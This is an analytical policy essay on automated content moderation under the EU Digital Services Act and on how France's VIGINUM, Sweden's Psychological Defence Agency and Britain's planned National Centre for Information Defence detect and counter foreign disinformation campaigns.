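Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. In Maynard's figures for the second half of 2025, platforms wholly or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39.1%. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of that total, and the platforms reported the data themselves. The two percentages don't establish a trend because Maynard includes partial reversals and covers only very large platforms that disclosed outcomes.

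The figures show that complaining is worthwhile, but not that 30% or 39% of all moderation decisions are wrong, because people who complain are more likely to have a good case. For example, a platform that removes a million posts, 20,000 of them by mistake, has an error rate of 2%. If 15,000 of the wronged users complain along with 25,000 others, and the platform decides every complaint correctly, it will reverse 37.5% of the contested decisions. The other 5,000 wronged users never complain, so their posts stay down.

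Reversals are also weak evidence of how well software handles disinformation. Both totals mix decisions by software with decisions by people, and disputes over politics with disputes over spam, nudity and copyright. A low reversal rate isn't proof of accuracy, because a platform that automatically rejected every complaint would have a rate of zero.

Article 15 should give a better measure, because it requires platforms to publish reports at least once a year that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, along with any safeguards. Very large platforms must report twice a year and break down accuracy by EU language. A single average could hide the fact that a classifier works well in German but badly in Maltese.

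But Article 15 doesn't define an error. If a platform counts only the decisions it reverses on appeal, it misses mistakes that nobody complained about and complaints that it wrongly rejected. Experts would produce a more useful figure by checking a random sample of restricted posts without knowing what the software decided. The EU's data protection authorities have warned that even small error rates on very large platforms can affect tens of thousands of users, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR*.

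The European Commission also runs a public database of statements of reasons, in which platforms indicate whether each decision was fully, partly or not automated. Researchers can use it to count automated removals and compare platforms, but it omits the posts themselves, so they can't check whether a particular post was a joke.

### Lawful falsehoods

The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaches EU law or a member state's law. A false claim that a candidate is ill may be defamatory in some countries, but much disinformation is lawful, so a platform that restricts it usually relies on its own terms.

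A ban on fake accounts is the simplest rule to enforce, because a reviewer doesn't have to decide whether the posts are true. Meta (2026) reports taking action against 692 million fake Facebook accounts of all kinds, not just political ones, worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. The voter should win a complaint under this rule, since her account is real. A rule against misleading claims about candidates would be harder to apply, because a reviewer would have to decide whether readers were likely to believe her caption, and reviewers may disagree.

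Article 34 also requires very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including harm to elections and public debate. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and proportionate steps against those risks. Under a recital in the Council of the European Union text, they should pay attention to disinformation even if it is lawful. In August 2026 the European Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms and ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

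These articles don't require a platform to remove the hospital rumour. It could instead change its ranking, label deepfakes, train more moderators or work with other platforms. Article 34 also lists harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk, so a platform that deletes a lot of satire has to report that too.

The voter may also have fewer rights when a platform acts on systemic risk. Articles 17 and 20 apply when a platform restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms. Suppose the platform instead responds to the campaign by showing everyone fewer posts from accounts less than a month old. It hasn't accused the voter of breaking a rule, so it may not owe her a statement of reasons or a complaint procedure. Ranking changes of this general kind are realistic, as eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* includes adjustments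 to recommender systems among the mitigation practices in use or under discussion.

She could reply that Article 14 requires the platform to disclose such restrictions in its terms, so applying one enforces those terms. This argument is stronger if the platform demotes her post under a published policy on misleading content than if it changes the ranking for everybody. Data protection law may not help much either. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the EU's data protection authorities adopted in September, accept that a recommender system's choice of content could be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if it has serious consequences. But that part of the guidelines is about people who see a feed, not people whose posts rank lower in it.

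The European Media Freedom Act gives news organisations a protection that ordinary users lack. Before a very large platform restricts a news organisation's content under its terms of service, it must normally give its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply. The platform doesn't have to give this notice when it is acting on its systemic-risk duties, so a newspaper could lose the protection in a disinformation case.

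### Stronger wording for terrorism and copyright

Two other EU laws require human involvement in terms that differ from the DSA's.

| Law | Wording | When a person becomes involved |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20(6) | Decisions "not solely on the basis of automated means" | After a complaint |
| Terrorist Content Regulation, Article 5(3) | "Human oversight and verification" | While the platform is using the software |
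| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | Removal and blocking decisions "subject to human review" | After a complaint |

Of the three laws, only the Terrorist Content Regulation of 2021 requires human involvement before anyone has complained. When a platform uses technical measures to keep terrorist content off its service, it must have safeguards, including human verification, to ensure accuracy and prevent the removal of other material. "Verification" suggests that staff should check what the software finds, although the regulation doesn't explicitly require them to check every item before removal. But the regulation also pushes platforms to remove content quickly, since they normally have one hour to carry out a removal order from an authority.

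The Copyright Directive of 2019 is clearer than the DSA about what a person must review. It requires human review of individual decisions to remove or block an upload, while Griffin and Stallman say the DSA leaves open whether review must cover individual decisions. This difference supports their reading slightly, because legislators had already required individual review in 2019 and chose different words for the DSA three years later. But the DSA still bans solely automated decisions on complaints.

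The directive also makes many sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to block works that rightsholders have identified. On a large platform, this means filtering. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the duty because it would lead platforms to block lawful speech. In April 2022 (case C-401/19), the Court dismissed the challenge because it considered the directive's safeguards sufficient:

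- A filter must be able to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads.
- Rightsholders must first give the platform the information it needs.
- Platforms don't have to block an upload if they would need to make their own independent assessment of whether it is lawful.
- Users must be able to rely on exceptions such as quotation, criticism and parody.
- Users must have a complaint procedure with human review, and access to outside dispute settlement and the courts.

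The Court treated the complaint procedure as an addition to the limits on filtering, so a platform can't use a filter that blocks large amounts of lawful content and then rely on human reviewers to restore it.

A law requiring platforms to filter out disinformation would have difficulty meeting this standard. A copyright filter compares an upload with a reference file, but no such file can show whether a claim about a candidate is false or whether the person repeating it intends to deceive. The platform would have to make the kind of independent assessment that the Court said copyright law could not require. The judgment is less useful to a voter when a platform chooses to filter her posts, because no law has forced it to block them.

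### Satire as a test

The voter's post contains the same picture as the campaign's posts, so software that only compares pictures would treat them alike. A language model that reads the caption might recognise the joke. But some of the evidence that she is joking is outside the post: she has posted jokes about politicians for years, her followers are laughing in the replies, and it is common knowledge in the country that the manifesto is 400 pages long. Even a conscientious reviewer who sees only the picture and a suspicion score has little basis for overruling the software.

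Human reviewers also disagree about context. In May 2023 a Pakistani politician called in parliament for officials, including himself, to be hanged. Meta's systems flagged a news video of the speech 45 times. One human reviewer found that the video broke the rule against inciting violence, and another found that it did not. Experts then decided to leave it up, and Meta's Oversight Board agreed in 2024. If only one reviewer handles a complaint about political humour, the result may depend on which reviewer it is.

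Exempting everything labelled "satire" wouldn't solve the problem, because a campaign's operators could add the label to their fake hospital pictures. Copyright law gives users a parody exception, but the DSA has no specific exception for satire, so the voter depends on the platform's own rules and its general duty under Article 14 to respect freedom of expression.

Random samples may also contain too little satire to measure how often the software misjudges it. If one removal in 500 is a joke, a sample of 1,000 removals will contain about two. A platform would have to look for satire in each language, and complaints are one of the best ways to find it. But if the platform restores only the posts of people who complain, the software will keep removing the same joke when others post it. After upholding the voter's complaint, the platform should stop treating the picture alone as grounds for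 removal and recheck other posts it removed on that basis.

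## How do France and Sweden limit their state detection agencies?

France's VIGINUM looks for covert foreign campaigns online but can't order anyone to remove what it finds. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency may examine only foreign actors, and it also leaves removal to others. Both countries want to detect campaigns without having officials police what citizens say to each other. The French rules are more detailed, and the government loosened some of them in early 2026.

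### VIGINUM's four criteria

VIGINUM is part of the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the French prime minister. It originally worked under two decrees. Decree 2021-922 of July 2021 created the agency, and Decree 2021-1587 of December 2021 allowed it to process personal data automatically to identify foreign digital interference (Confrontations Europe, 2024).

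VIGINUM's *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2025) lists four criteria for such interference:

- it could harm the fundamental interests of the nation;
- its content is manifestly inaccurate or misleading;
- someone deliberately spreads it, or means to, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means;
- a foreign state or foreign non-state body is directly or indirectly involved.

An operation must meet all four criteria. The decree's definition, as quoted at a 2023 hearing in France's lower house, the Assemblée nationale, covers allegations and claims of fact, so an opinion should fall outside it, however offensive.

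The second criterion constrains VIGINUM less than it appears to. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 68* (2026) records a closed hearing in April at which the agency's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said that 80% of operations exploit true material and 20% invent something. Most cases must therefore depend on the word "misleading", which leaves analysts a lot of discretion. At another 2026 hearing in the Assemblée nationale, an official described falsity as a minor criterion and inauthentic amplification as an essential one. This emphasis protects people who are merely wrong, but it also allows the agency to investigate a campaign that uses fake accounts to spread accurate stories in a misleading way.

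The rumour about the candidate's illness would probably meet the third criterion, since fake local newspapers are citing each other. If she is well, it also meets the second. Whether it meets the fourth is unclear because nobody yet knows who started the rumour.

The criteria require artificial spread, so they exclude open propaganda. Nicolas Roche, who heads the SGDSN, told deputies that the American MAGA movement rarely hides, since someone with 60 million followers has no need to. VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, said in an interview with Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*, that such influence raises questions about election integrity but lies outside the agency's remit. Officials have also told the Assemblée nationale about campaigns by authentic accounts that use no artificial amplification. A foreign government could therefore stay outside VIGINUM's remit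 by spreading false claims openly.

Foreign businesses can fall within VIGINUM's remit even if they have no political aim. Dhiver said that operations that post sensational content to earn advertising revenue often meet all four criteria. This is a broad reading of harm to the nation's fundamental interests, so a VIGINUM finding of "foreign interference" doesn't always imply a hostile state.

### What the agency may collect

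VIGINUM's analysts first observe a topic, then set technical criteria for selecting content, and only then start collecting data. Collection must be proportionate and limited in time. Under the 2021 rules, they could collect only public content, and only from platforms with more than five million unique visitors a month in France. The SGDSN published the full list of 16 services, which included Facebook, TikTok, Telegram, Google Search and a video game forum.

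Analysts could collect from sites that require an account, but not from closed groups or private messages. The rules also barred facial recognition and voice identification.

In early 2026 the government merged the two decrees into one and changed some of these limits. Roche described the main changes to the Assemblée nationale.

| Subject | 2021 rules | Since early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of platform | More than five million unique visitors a month in France | No minimum |
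| Keeping data | Four months at most | Slightly longer |
| Ethics and scientific committee | Receives information, makes recommendations and publishes an annual report | Also has wider powers to supervise daily work, and publishes an opinion on VIGINUM's annual report |

Roche said that some operations start on very small platforms, and that analysts need to keep a record of the technical traces left by networks designed to last. Both reasons are plausible, but he didn't tell deputies the new time limit. He also said that VIGINUM needed to reach more "closed" platforms, which seems to conflict with the earlier ban on collecting from closed groups. He insisted that the agency still uses only open sources. If so, it may now collect posts from a public forum with 2,000 members but not its members' private messages.

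The limit to foreign actors restricts VIGINUM's conclusions more than its data collection. Analysts usually can't tell whether a network is foreign until they have studied it, and by then they have gathered data on any real voters who took part. In 2024 the agency detected 259 inauthentic phenomena and linked 174 of them to foreign digital interference. It looked into the other 85, about a third, without establishing such a link, though some may still have been foreign if the evidence was insufficient. Brillant later told deputies that the agency had detected around 300 foreign operations in 2024, which matches neither published figure.

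VIGINUM uses AI to find bots, spot images that are probably artificial, sort posts by theme and match translated or reworded texts. At the end of 2024, eight of its 56 staff were on the data team. Brillant said that the agency's real skill lies in its analysts, who follow one piece of data to the next until they reach the account that first spread a story.

That gives people a central role in practice, but the safeguards in the activity report mostly concern data, such as how long VIGINUM can keep a voter's posts. They protect her less against being mistaken for a bot, because they don't set a maximum error rate for the bot detector or require a second analyst to check a finding.

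### The ethics committee and the CNIL

An ethics and scientific committee follows VIGINUM's work. At the end of 2024 it had eight members under Jean-Luc Sauron, who sits on the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises the government on legal matters. The others included two journalists, a diplomat, a computer scientist and a board member of the media regulator, Arcom.

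The committee has unusually good access to VIGINUM's work. It receives every analysis note the agency writes and regular information about data collection, and it can send the agency recommendations. According to Roche, the 2026 decree extended the committee's supervision of daily work, especially collection, to compensate for the looser limits. The committee could in principle notice that a search was collecting data on ordinary voters while the search was still running, whereas outside reviewers often see a case only after someone complains.

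The committee's independence is limited. It sits under the head of the SGDSN, who is also responsible for VIGINUM. In 2024 one of its members was deputy head of the cyber command at the interior ministry, which helps to run elections. During the 2026 local elections the committee also belonged to the network of public bodies that discussed VIGINUM's findings. Taking part in these discussions helps the committee to understand decisions, but makes it harder for it to criticise them later.

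The CNIL, France's data protection authority, advises on the rules, and Roche also described VIGINUM as under its supervision. The government consulted the CNIL before adopting the December 2021 decree. In a report on that year's work, available through Vie publique, the SGDSN wrote that it had taken account of remarks by the CNIL and the Conseil d'État, notably on the committee's role. Roche told deputies that the CNIL had also agreed to the 2026 changes, including the end of the five-million threshold.

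### Detection without enforcement

If VIGINUM examined the hospital rumour, several bodies would share the decisions. VIGINUM would detect the network and decide whether it met the four criteria. Brillant said the agency's work stops there. It gathers indications, while other services, notably the intelligence agencies, look for proof of who is responsible. The foreign minister has used VIGINUM's findings several times to denounce a campaign publicly. After the vote, only a judge can decide whether interference distorted the result.

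VIGINUM can't order a platform to do anything, and Dhiver said it can't even ask for content to be removed. It reports inauthentic accounts that break a platform's terms, and the platform decides whether to suspend them.

Reporting an account differs little from asking for its posts to be removed. If a platform suspends the account, its posts usually disappear too, so VIGINUM's reports are referrals in practice.

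Platforms are also less free to refuse than they seem. Roche said that they cooperated better during the local elections than at other times, probably in part because the SGDSN had announced that it would publish a weekly bulletin. Platforms, he said, don't like officials publicly shaming them for failing to cooperate. He presented this as a success, and it may well have sped up the removal of fake accounts. But it also means that VIGINUM can put pressure on platforms without legal powers, and therefore without the procedures that normally come with them.

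Fake websites with .fr addresses go through a better-defined process. VIGINUM reports them to Afnic, the association that manages the .fr domain, which emails the registered owners and asks them to confirm their identity. Brillant said that in 99% of cases nobody replied and Afnic suspended the site, which takes about six days. Afnic doesn't have to judge whether an article is true, and a genuine owner can keep the site by answering. A small local publisher who misses the email could still have its site suspended during a campaign.

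These limits apply to VIGINUM, not to the French state as a whole. The foreign ministry monitors overt hostile messages and answers them through an X account called French Response. In October 2026, France also created an "information strike force" against disinformation about French companies, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). A government could avoid VIGINUM's rules by giving new tasks to a body that doesn't have to follow them.

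### The local elections of March 2026

France held local elections on 15 and 22 March 2026. In January the government set up a network to protect them, bringing together the SGDSN, VIGINUM, the interior ministry, the government's general secretariat, Arcom, the campaign finance regulator and the ethics committee. The network met weekly from February, and the SGDSN published a bulletin each Friday, even when VIGINUM had found nothing.

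Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026) reports that VIGINUM flagged four foreign incidents and that partners blocked nearly 200 accounts. Dhiver confirmed the number of incidents. In April, Roche had said "four or five" because officials were still discussing how to count them. Neither Roche, Brillant nor Dhiver gave a total for blocked accounts, so that figure depends on Alliance4Europe, a non-governmental organisation that tracks influence operations.

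Dhiver described the four operations:

- Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, imitated the campaign website of Pierre-Yves Bournazel, a candidate for mayor of Paris, and misrepresented his programme.
- Matriochka, also pro-Russian, circulated fake news reports that imitated outlets such as *Le Monde* and BFM TV.
- Hydras Danbau, which was new to VIGINUM, used more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 French-language websites to spread divisive content, some of it about candidates.
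- Rokh Solis, also new, used fake websites and accounts to smear the left-wing party La France Insoumise and several of its candidates.

The Rokh Solis operation shows how long attribution can take. VIGINUM detected it in March. François Piquemal, a targeted candidate, later reminded the government in the Assemblée nationale's *Ingérences étrangères lors des élections municipales* that the agency had issued a warning on 9 March, six days before the first round of the municipal elections. VIGINUM published its technical report on 11 June, more than eleven weeks after the second round.

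The Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report* summarises those findings. It describes four websites with common technical features and the accounts on TikTok, Instagram, X and Facebook that promoted them in a coordinated way. According to Dhiver, the evidence of a foreign actor in Israel included Hebrew characters in some of the websites' metadata, the location of some accounts, and posts associated with ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation. The posts are weak evidence by themselves, because plenty of real French people might share ELNET's posts. VIGINUM thought the operation might share features with the work of an Israeli company called Blackcore, but couldn't identify a sponsor from open sources.

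Before the report came out, Arnaud Le Gall, a deputy from La France Insoumise, suggested that officials find it easier to accuse hostile states than friendly ones. Roche replied that VIGINUM knew Storm-1516's infrastructure well, whereas it had to investigate the other operation from scratch. Brillant's figures support Roche's explanation. Analysts can link a new incident to a known operation in six hours, but a new operation may take two and a half months. VIGINUM's later decision to publish the link to Israel also counts against Le Gall's suspicion. Even so, candidates targeted by a new operation may not get an answer before the vote, while those whose attackers are familiar will.

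Officials also had to choose between exposing an operation and watching it for longer to find its source. Outside elections, they prefer to keep watching. During the campaign, they informed the affected candidates and parties first, then published before they had finished investigating. This was probably the right choice for voters, but early bulletins need careful wording because investigators may later find that an operation had a different origin than first thought.

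Dhiver said that none of the four operations became very visible, and partly credited public exposure and the information VIGINUM shared with platforms. It is hard to know how much these measures helped, because the operations might have failed anyway and VIGINUM was assessing its own work. Views are also a poor measure of harm, as Brillant acknowledged. He cited Azerbaijani accounts whose posts about New Caledonia got only a few dozen views but probably hardened the positions of some pro-independence leaders.

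Roche chairs the election network himself, although the government appoints him. He told deputies it was still an open question whether the 2027 presidential election should have a more independent arrangement, perhaps modelled on the commission that oversees presidential campaigns.

### Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency

Brillant told deputies that Sweden had the only body equivalent to VIGINUM. Sweden's government opened the Psychological Defence Agency in January 2022 and set its tasks by ordinance. The agency identifies and analyses foreign influence campaigns against Sweden and helps counter them. It also coordinates the country's psychological defence, which includes training officials and helping the public recognise manipulation. The French deputy Laetitia Saint-Paul said at the April hearing that Swedes know their agency far better than the French know VIGINUM.

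The main limit on Sweden's agency is the same as VIGINUM's. It can look only at the behaviour of foreign actors, a senior analyst told a security forum in October 2026, according to Alliance4Europe. This protects domestic debate but can leave gaps. For example, Sweden's central bank, not the agency, first spotted one recent network of AI-run accounts for hire on X.

In Sweden, supervision relies more on institutions that oversee the whole state. The Parliamentary Ombudsmen and the Chancellor of Justice can investigate the agency as they can other public authorities, and the data protection authority can examine how it handles personal data. The constitution also bars ministers from telling an agency how to apply the law in a particular case, whereas VIGINUM is part of the French prime minister's security apparatus. But the French committee routinely sees every analysis note, while a Swedish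 ombudsman oversees many other agencies and usually needs a reason to investigate.

Platforms can be slow to act, as Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026 showed. In August, Matriochka circulated videos that imitated the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* and other news organisations. X removed them six days after publication, after they had peaked. Alliance4Europe also logged 8,505 fake accounts on X from a commercial network run mainly from Benin and Nigeria, and found that X had acted on fewer than 1% of them. These figures suggest that leaving the decision to platforms protects fake accounts as well as real voters, though they don't show how X responds to the Swedish agency's own reports.

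Alliance4Europe concludes that governments should concentrate on faster disruption. It runs a response network that it wants Britain's planned National Centre for Information Defence to join, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

### Mixed campaigns and advice that nobody has to follow

A rule that separates foreign campaigns from domestic debate works badly when the two overlap. Protests over domestic grievances began in France in October 2026, and Alliance4Europe found no sign that foreigners had started them. But the pro-Russian Pravda network published 4,299 articles about the protests in 17 languages, and nine in ten were copies that appeared within five minutes of the original.

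VIGINUM could reasonably expose the network without investigating the protesters. It would be harder to decide how to treat a French influencer whose posts the network copied, or one who took foreign money without disclosing it. During the 2024 Olympics, VIGINUM treated a coordinated set of influencer posts on X as part of a foreign operation, though the influencers' accounts and some of their opinions may have been real.

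The same difficulty can arise when the original complaint is sincere. In 2022 the Swedish agency helped counter a false claim that social services were kidnapping Muslim children. Some of the protesters were parents whose children Swedish authorities had taken into care. An agency can correct the false claim, but if it describes the whole movement as foreign influence, it discredits people with a genuine grievance against the state.

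The four French criteria don't resolve this, because they apply to an operation as a whole and not to each person who takes part in it. In the hospital case, foreign operators might control 120 of the 300 accounts while real voters run the other 180. VIGINUM could correctly call the operation foreign interference. It should then report only the 120 foreign-run accounts to the platform, because it reports accounts for being inauthentic and the voters' accounts are real. But this protects the voters only if analysts sort the accounts correctly, and VIGINUM may keep the voters' posts in its files in the meantime.

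The ethics committee might conclude from the analysts' notes that 40 of the supposedly fake accounts belong to real people. It could recommend that VIGINUM take them off the list, but it can only recommend, so the agency could send the list unchanged. The committee could then criticise that choice in its annual report or in its new opinion on VIGINUM's activities. With five weeks left before the vote, either would probably appear too late to help the 40 people get their accounts back.

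## What rules would bind Britain's new National Centre for Information Defence?

Britain plans a counterpart to the French and Swedish agencies but has published no rules for it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the National Centre for Information Defence at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Unless Parliament passes a new law, general legislation on human rights, data protection and surveillance will govern the centre, and courts will be able to review its decisions. These laws would give some protection to a voter whose account the centre wrongly linked to a foreign campaign, but none of them clearly requires a person to check a flag before it reaches a platform.

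### What "disrupt" might mean

Burnham said he was asking security chiefs to begin work on a centre "to detect, attribute and disrupt these kinds of hostile state information attacks" (*UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN*, 2026). He accused Russian agencies of forging the branding of 28 British organisations, amplifying far-right narratives and trying to interfere in the 2019 general election.

The Cabinet Office appears to be leading the early work, according to *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026). Intelligence agencies, police and social media companies are helping to work out how the centre could operate. On 19 November, Alliance4Europe wrote that the centre's remit was still undefined. The government does not appear to have said what legal basis the centre will have, which AI tools it will use or who will oversee it.

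France and Sweden already detect foreign campaigns and help to attribute them, but disrupting them is less familiar. Sophie Williams-Dunning, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, told Martin that VIGINUM has no explicit mandate to disrupt campaigns. She thought Burnham's wording suggested something closer to "defending forward", which means going after the source of an attack instead of waiting for the attack. British authorities can already disrupt a campaign in several ways, but the powers are split between different bodies.

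| Way to disrupt a campaign | Who can do it now | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a platform to suspend accounts | Any department | The platform can refuse, but no statute sets a procedure for asking |
| Fine a platform that doesn't tackle foreign interference | Ofcom, the communications regulator | The duty covers criminal offences, not disinformation in general |
| Prosecute those responsible | Police and prosecutors | They must prove a link to a foreign power |
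| Freeze assets or ban travel | Ministers | The target must meet the criteria in sanctions law |
| Attack the campaign's computer systems | The National Cyber Force, a joint military and intelligence unit | Operations need legal authorisation, but the public learns little about them |

If the centre only coordinates these bodies, each must still meet its own legal test. Informal requests to platforms have the fewest rules and are the easiest to use. An official who can't prove that the accounts spreading the hospital rumour serve a foreign power can't secure a conviction for foreign interference, but can still email a platform about the accounts.

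### Two reviews with different conclusions

The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (March 2026) found that seven departments shared responsibility for countering foreign information manipulation and none led the work. The committee recommended a public-facing National Counter Disinformation Centre. Under its proposal, the centre would have a basis in statute, Parliament would oversee it, and its instructions would be to understand, identify and combat foreign campaigns against Britain.

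The recommendation doesn't specify which parliamentary committee would oversee the centre or whether its members could see secret material. The models it cites don't settle this either. VIGINUM rests on decrees and Sweden's agency on a government ordinance, so neither has the statutory basis that the committee wants for the British centre. The National Cyber Security Centre, which the committee also praises, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and has no founding statute of its own.

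The committee was keener to encourage new AI tools than to limit them. The Foreign Office told it that officials already use "internal and third-party tools with AI-enhanced capabilities" to follow false narratives across languages and platforms. The committee recommended a "sandbox" in which departments, intelligence agencies and foreign partners could experiment with such tools. It recorded concerns that AI moderation on platforms may misread context and label legitimate posts as harmful, but when it recommended the sandbox, it didn't ask the government to measure errors or have people review the output.

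By contrast, Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant who examined foreign financial interference in British politics for the government, thought that merging the various teams would be "disruptive and unproductive". In *The Rycroft Review*, he reported that he couldn't find one official who could confidently explain how all the parts of the system fitted together, and he asked for a minister and a senior official with clear responsibility. He also thought existing law on hostile content on social media was adequate but needed better enforcement.

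The Foreign Affairs Committee recommended a statutory centre, but Rycroft did not. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the committee, was therefore mistaken when she told the Commons on 16 June that both had done so. Westminster Brief reproduces the exchange.

The two reports also disagree about the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to act against the criminal offence of foreign interference. Rycroft called the Act an adequate way to get hostile state content taken down. The Foreign Affairs Committee thought the need to show that a foreign power was behind a post set the bar too high, and wanted an urgent review. Williams-Dunning agrees with the committee that the offence has been hard to use. But Ofcom had taken no enforcement action over foreign interference when Rycroft reported, so it is difficult to tell how much of the problem is due to the law and how much to the lack of enforcement.

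Rycroft was more cautious than the committee about policing speech. He argued that democracy has to tolerate "an uncomfortable level of noise" and false information, especially from ordinary citizens. He also said the government couldn't yet tell how much hostile activity there is online or whether it changes how people vote. A large study of the 2020 US election found very little change in behaviour among people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram. If ministers can't measure the harm, they will find it harder to justify strong powers as proportionate.

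Yet Rycroft also wanted the government to use its "convening power" to get platforms to remove illicit content in real time. In practice, officials would contact companies directly, without waiting for a regulator or court. He also thought no new law was needed, so the fastest response would be subject to the least formal procedure.

The government accepted Rycroft's recommendation on leadership and gave the job to the Home Office's Permanent Secretary, its most senior civil servant. That official reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, so the appointment didn't create the parliamentary oversight the Foreign Affairs Committee wanted. The committee published the government's response to its report on 8 June. Eight days later, Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty told Thornberry that he couldn't promise a statutory centre "at the moment" but that the government was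 looking closely at the idea. Burnham has since promised a centre but has not said whether it will be statutory.

### The record of earlier British units

Much of the distrust of the new centre comes from the work of the Counter Disinformation Unit, a government team that monitored online content during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2023 the unit moved to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers later renamed it the National Security Online Information Team.

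Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, reported in January 2023 that the unit, a Cabinet Office team and the army's 77th Brigade had monitored critics of pandemic policy. The units' files included comments by the Conservative MP David Davis and the newspaper columnist Peter Hitchens. Jake Hurfurt, who works for Big Brother Watch, argues in *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship* (2026) that the 77th Brigade is an example of mission creep, because officials had said its pandemic work was internationally focused.

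The government replied in 2023 that the Counter Disinformation Unit used public information to follow narratives and trends, not individuals. It said officials were banned from referring content to platforms if it came from politicians, political parties or journalists, and that platforms made their own decisions about everything else.

Both accounts could be largely true. The ban covered referrals, so officials could still record an MP's post in a report without sending it to a platform. Scientists and ordinary voters had no such protection. Even an MP might reasonably object to being recorded, because people may speak less freely if they think a government unit is recording what they say.

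The unit also paid Logically, a company that used AI to search social media for disinformation. In 2025 Big Brother Watch published documents about a newer AI tool, the Counter Disinformation Data Platform, which the company Faculty was building for the government. According to the documents, the platform was then focused on national security, but officials could redirect it to any priority area. A tool that finds coordinated posts about Ukraine can also find coordinated posts about hospital closures, so any limit on the subjects officials may search for has to come from the rules they work under.

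Emails that the US House Judiciary Committee released in 2025 show that British officials contacted TikTok about "concerning narratives", including claims of "two-tier" policing, during the riots that followed the Southport murders in summer 2024. The government said that it made no apology for flagging posts that broke platforms' own rules and could lead to violence. That is a strong reason to refer a post urging people to burn down a hotel, but a weak reason to raise the claim that police treat some groups more harshly than others, which is a political opinion even if it is wrong. The emails show that officials discussed opinions as well as threats with TikTok, but they don't prove that TikTok removed anyone's criticism of the police.

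The team was still working for the science department in January 2026, according to the summary of a minister's letter in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Correspondence with the Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026). Burnham abolished that department in his first week in office. RUSI's *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* says the department's share of work on information threats passed to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which also took over responsibility for the Online Safety Act. It is unclear whether the monitoring team moved too, or whether the new centre will absorb it. If the centre absorbs the team, ministers will need to decide whether it also inherits the team's software, files and ban on referring politicians' posts.

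### The "Ministry of Truth" charge

Nigel Farage, who leads the right-wing party Reform UK, responded to Burnham's speech with a video claiming that the prime minister was setting up a "Ministry of Truth" to attack free speech (Mahmood, 2026, *Nigel Farage brutally mocked for hysterical claim*). In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the ministry of that name rewrites history. *Andy Burnham's Ministry of Truth* (spiked, 2026) likewise predicts a "dystopian crusade to crush wrongthink".

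The government has announced nothing that supports such an extreme prediction. Burnham described attacks by hostile states, and Defence Secretary Wes Streeting said the government was "not interested in policing domestic political dissent", as Hurfurt reports. But a minister's assurance isn't a legal limit, and people had heard similar assurances about the 77th Brigade. Critics can believe Burnham and still worry about what a later government might do with the same centre.

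Nina Jankowicz (2026), in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, supports the centre but criticises how Burnham announced it. She led the US Disinformation Governance Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 and soon abandoned after Republicans also called it a "Ministry of Truth". She likes the centre's defensive name and Burnham's emphasis on helping people to resist manipulation, but thinks he should have explained what "detect, attribute and disrupt" mean and ruled out censoring domestic speech. She also thinks it was a mistake to highlight far-right narratives, and would have talked about how disinformation can deprive people of their savings or their vote.

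Her experience makes her a useful source on how such bodies lose public trust, although she has an obvious stake in the argument. The main problem is that there were no rules to explain, though a clearer speech would have helped. *In the UK's fight against foreign disinformation* (2026), published in December by the foreign policy institute Chatham House, calls the centre "vital" but also recommends that Britain make better use of its existing resources. That recommendation fits Rycroft's finding that most of the necessary capabilities already exist somewhere in government.

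### Acting on behaviour instead of opinions

To address the free-speech objection, Alliance4Europe wants the centre to target the behaviour and infrastructure of hostile actors, not speech or individuals. It says this keeps lawful speech out of scope "by design". Investigators can identify fake accounts, cloned websites and paid amplification without deciding whether anyone's opinion is correct.

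Two British cases in the Foreign Affairs Committee's report show why this is attractive. In the first, more than 1,300 X accounts posed as young Scottish supporters of independence. Many stopped posting when Iran's internet went down, then resumed a few weeks later. This is good evidence that someone in Iran was running them, whatever one thinks of Scottish independence.

The second case relies on the content of posts. A researcher counted Reddit posts that called London "dangerous" or "lawless" and found that they rose from 874 in 2008 to 258,444 in 2024. Reddit also grew greatly over that period, although the committee includes a chart showing that the proportion of such posts rose over four years. Some of the accounts appear to be AI-generated, but nobody knows who runs them, and many Londoners sincerely complain about crime. A centre that started from this count would collect a lot of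 ordinary political speech.

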